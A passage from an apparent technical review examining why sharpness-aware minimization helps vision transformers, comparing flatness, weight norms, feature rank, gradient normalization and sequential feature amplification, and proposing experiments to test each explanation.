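| Only the last epochs | CIFAR-100, accuracy | Convolutional networks on CIFAR | Yes |
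| Smaller groups of images | No controlled test | Small ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Unclear |

None of the three rows includes a ViT with both accuracy and sharpness measured. The ImageNet ViTs of Müller and colleagues would be the best place to start. If SAM-ON left them as sharp as AdamW does, low overall sharpness could not explain a ViT's gain. If it flattened them as much as ordinary SAM does, the WideResNet result would seem peculiar to convolutional networks.

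### What changes inside a ViT trained with SAM

SAM changes more than curvature, and any of the other changes could contribute to the gain. Chen and colleagues measured several of them in ViT-B/16:

| | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | 269.3 | 353.8 |
| Length of the activations, first block | 104.9 | 117.0 |
| Length of the activations, sixth block | 104.3 | 120.3 |
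| Length of the activations, last block | 138.1 | 97.2 |
| Miss rate on blended images | 57.9% | 39.6% |

The larger weights are surprising if SAM is seen as an ordinary regularizer like weight decay, which makes weights smaller. The effect is stronger in the MLP-Mixer, whose weight norm rises from 197.6 to 389.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that weight decay alone may not regularize these networks well. Larger weights also lower the measured sharpness, but according to the rough correction for weight size, this accounts for only a small part of SAM's flattening.

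The paper's abstract attributes the smoother loss to fewer active neurons in the first few layers, but the evidence comes mainly from the MLP-Mixer. In the ViT, activity fell in the first layer, but by less than in the Mixer. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a 35-fold drop in λ_max.

SAM also seems to give clearer attention maps. Chen and colleagues averaged the class token's attention over all heads in the last layer of ViT-S/16, and the areas of high attention followed the objects more closely with SAM. This is a judgement by eye on a handful of images, and a clearer map need not mean that the network's prediction depends on the object.

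The lower miss rate on blended images is stronger evidence of a change and suggests that the network behaves more linearly between images. But strong augmentation lowered the rate further than SAM did and gave slightly lower accuracy, so linear behaviour does not track accuracy closely either.

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these changes causes the gain. One could, for instance, train a ViT with SAM while holding the length of its weight vector at the value it reaches without SAM. If accuracy stayed near 79.9%, the larger weights would be a side effect.

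### Low-rank features

One explanation that does not depend on flatness is that SAM makes a network represent images with fewer independent features. Müller and colleagues, who credit this finding to Andriushchenko, Bahri and others, checked it on their WideResNet. The rank of the features was about 4,004 with SGD, 3,798 with SAM and 3,728 with SAM-ON.

Feature rank has one advantage over sharpness as an explanation for the gains, because it falls with both SAM and SAM-ON. But it falls by only 5% to 7%, and a lower rank does not always mean higher accuracy. An adaptive variant of SAM had the lowest rank, 3,613, but was less accurate than its normalization-only version, whose rank was 3,725. Lower rank could also be a result of better training rather than its cause. These measurements come from a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, and the features of an ImageNet ViT may not change in the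 same way.

### The role of dividing by the gradient's length

*The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Dai, Ahn and Sra, 2023) studies the step in SAM's update that divides by the gradient's length, so that every perturbation has length ρ. This normalization is unrelated to normalization layers.

Dividing the gradient by its length makes a big difference near a minimum. If the gradient has length 0.001 and ρ is 0.1, SAM still moves the weights by 0.1 before computing its second gradient. Without the division, it would move them by only 0.0001 and behave almost like ordinary gradient descent.

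Dai and colleagues argue that the division stabilizes SAM and lets it keep drifting along a connected set of minima once the loss is small, and that these properties make SAM less sensitive to its settings. This account is compatible with the flatness explanation, since the drift could lead to flatter points, as in Zhou and colleagues' valley example. It differs in emphasis, attributing SAM's advantage to continued movement between equally good solutions. The analysis covers convex and non-convex functions in general, not ViTs specifically.

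### Learning minor features first

Moon, Si and Yun (2026) offer a more distinct alternative in *Minor First, Major Last*. They show that SAM can change which features a network relies on during training, and that this effect requires more than one layer.

In linear diagonal networks, the layers multiply together entry by entry to give one coefficient per input feature. When a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly, SAM and gradient descent end up with the same direction of coefficients in a one-layer network. With two layers, they can take very different paths, even on a dataset with a single example.

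Take an example with features μ = (1, 2), so that the second feature is the stronger one, and give both layers the same weights w. Leaving out a factor that affects both features equally, SAM makes the weight for feature j grow at a relative rate of

μⱼ(1 − cμⱼ), with c = ρ / (√2 · ‖μ ⊙ w‖).

With ordinary gradient descent, c = 0 and the growth rates are 1 for the weak feature and 2 for the strong one, so the strong feature always grows faster. With SAM, the perturbation weakens the strong feature more. If ρ = 1 and all the weights are 0.79, c is 0.4 and the rates are 0.6 for the weak feature and 0.4 for the strong one. When the weights reach 3.16, c falls to 0.1 and the rates become 0.9 and 1.6, so the network builds up the weak feature first and the strong one later.

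Moon and colleagues call this sequential feature amplification and attribute it to the division by the gradient's length. If training continued forever, a two-layer network trained to zero loss would reach the same direction with ordinary SAM as with gradient descent. The amplification still matters because real training stops much earlier. A variant of SAM that perturbs every weight by the same amount can change even the final direction. In a two-layer network trained with this variant, a feature whose weights start below ρ fades away, however useful it is.

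The exact results hold for linear networks without attention, and the step-by-step account of how features grow comes from a dataset with a single example. Moon and colleagues also report supporting experiments on synthetic and real data. They suggest the effect may help explain a separate 2026 finding that SAM captures unusual patterns in the data better than gradient descent does.

If something similar happens in ViTs, SAM would help by making them learn weaker visual cues that ordinary training neglects. One could test this without measuring sharpness: build a dataset in which a strong cue and a weak cue both predict the class, train one ViT with SAM and another without it, and then remove the strong cue from the test images.
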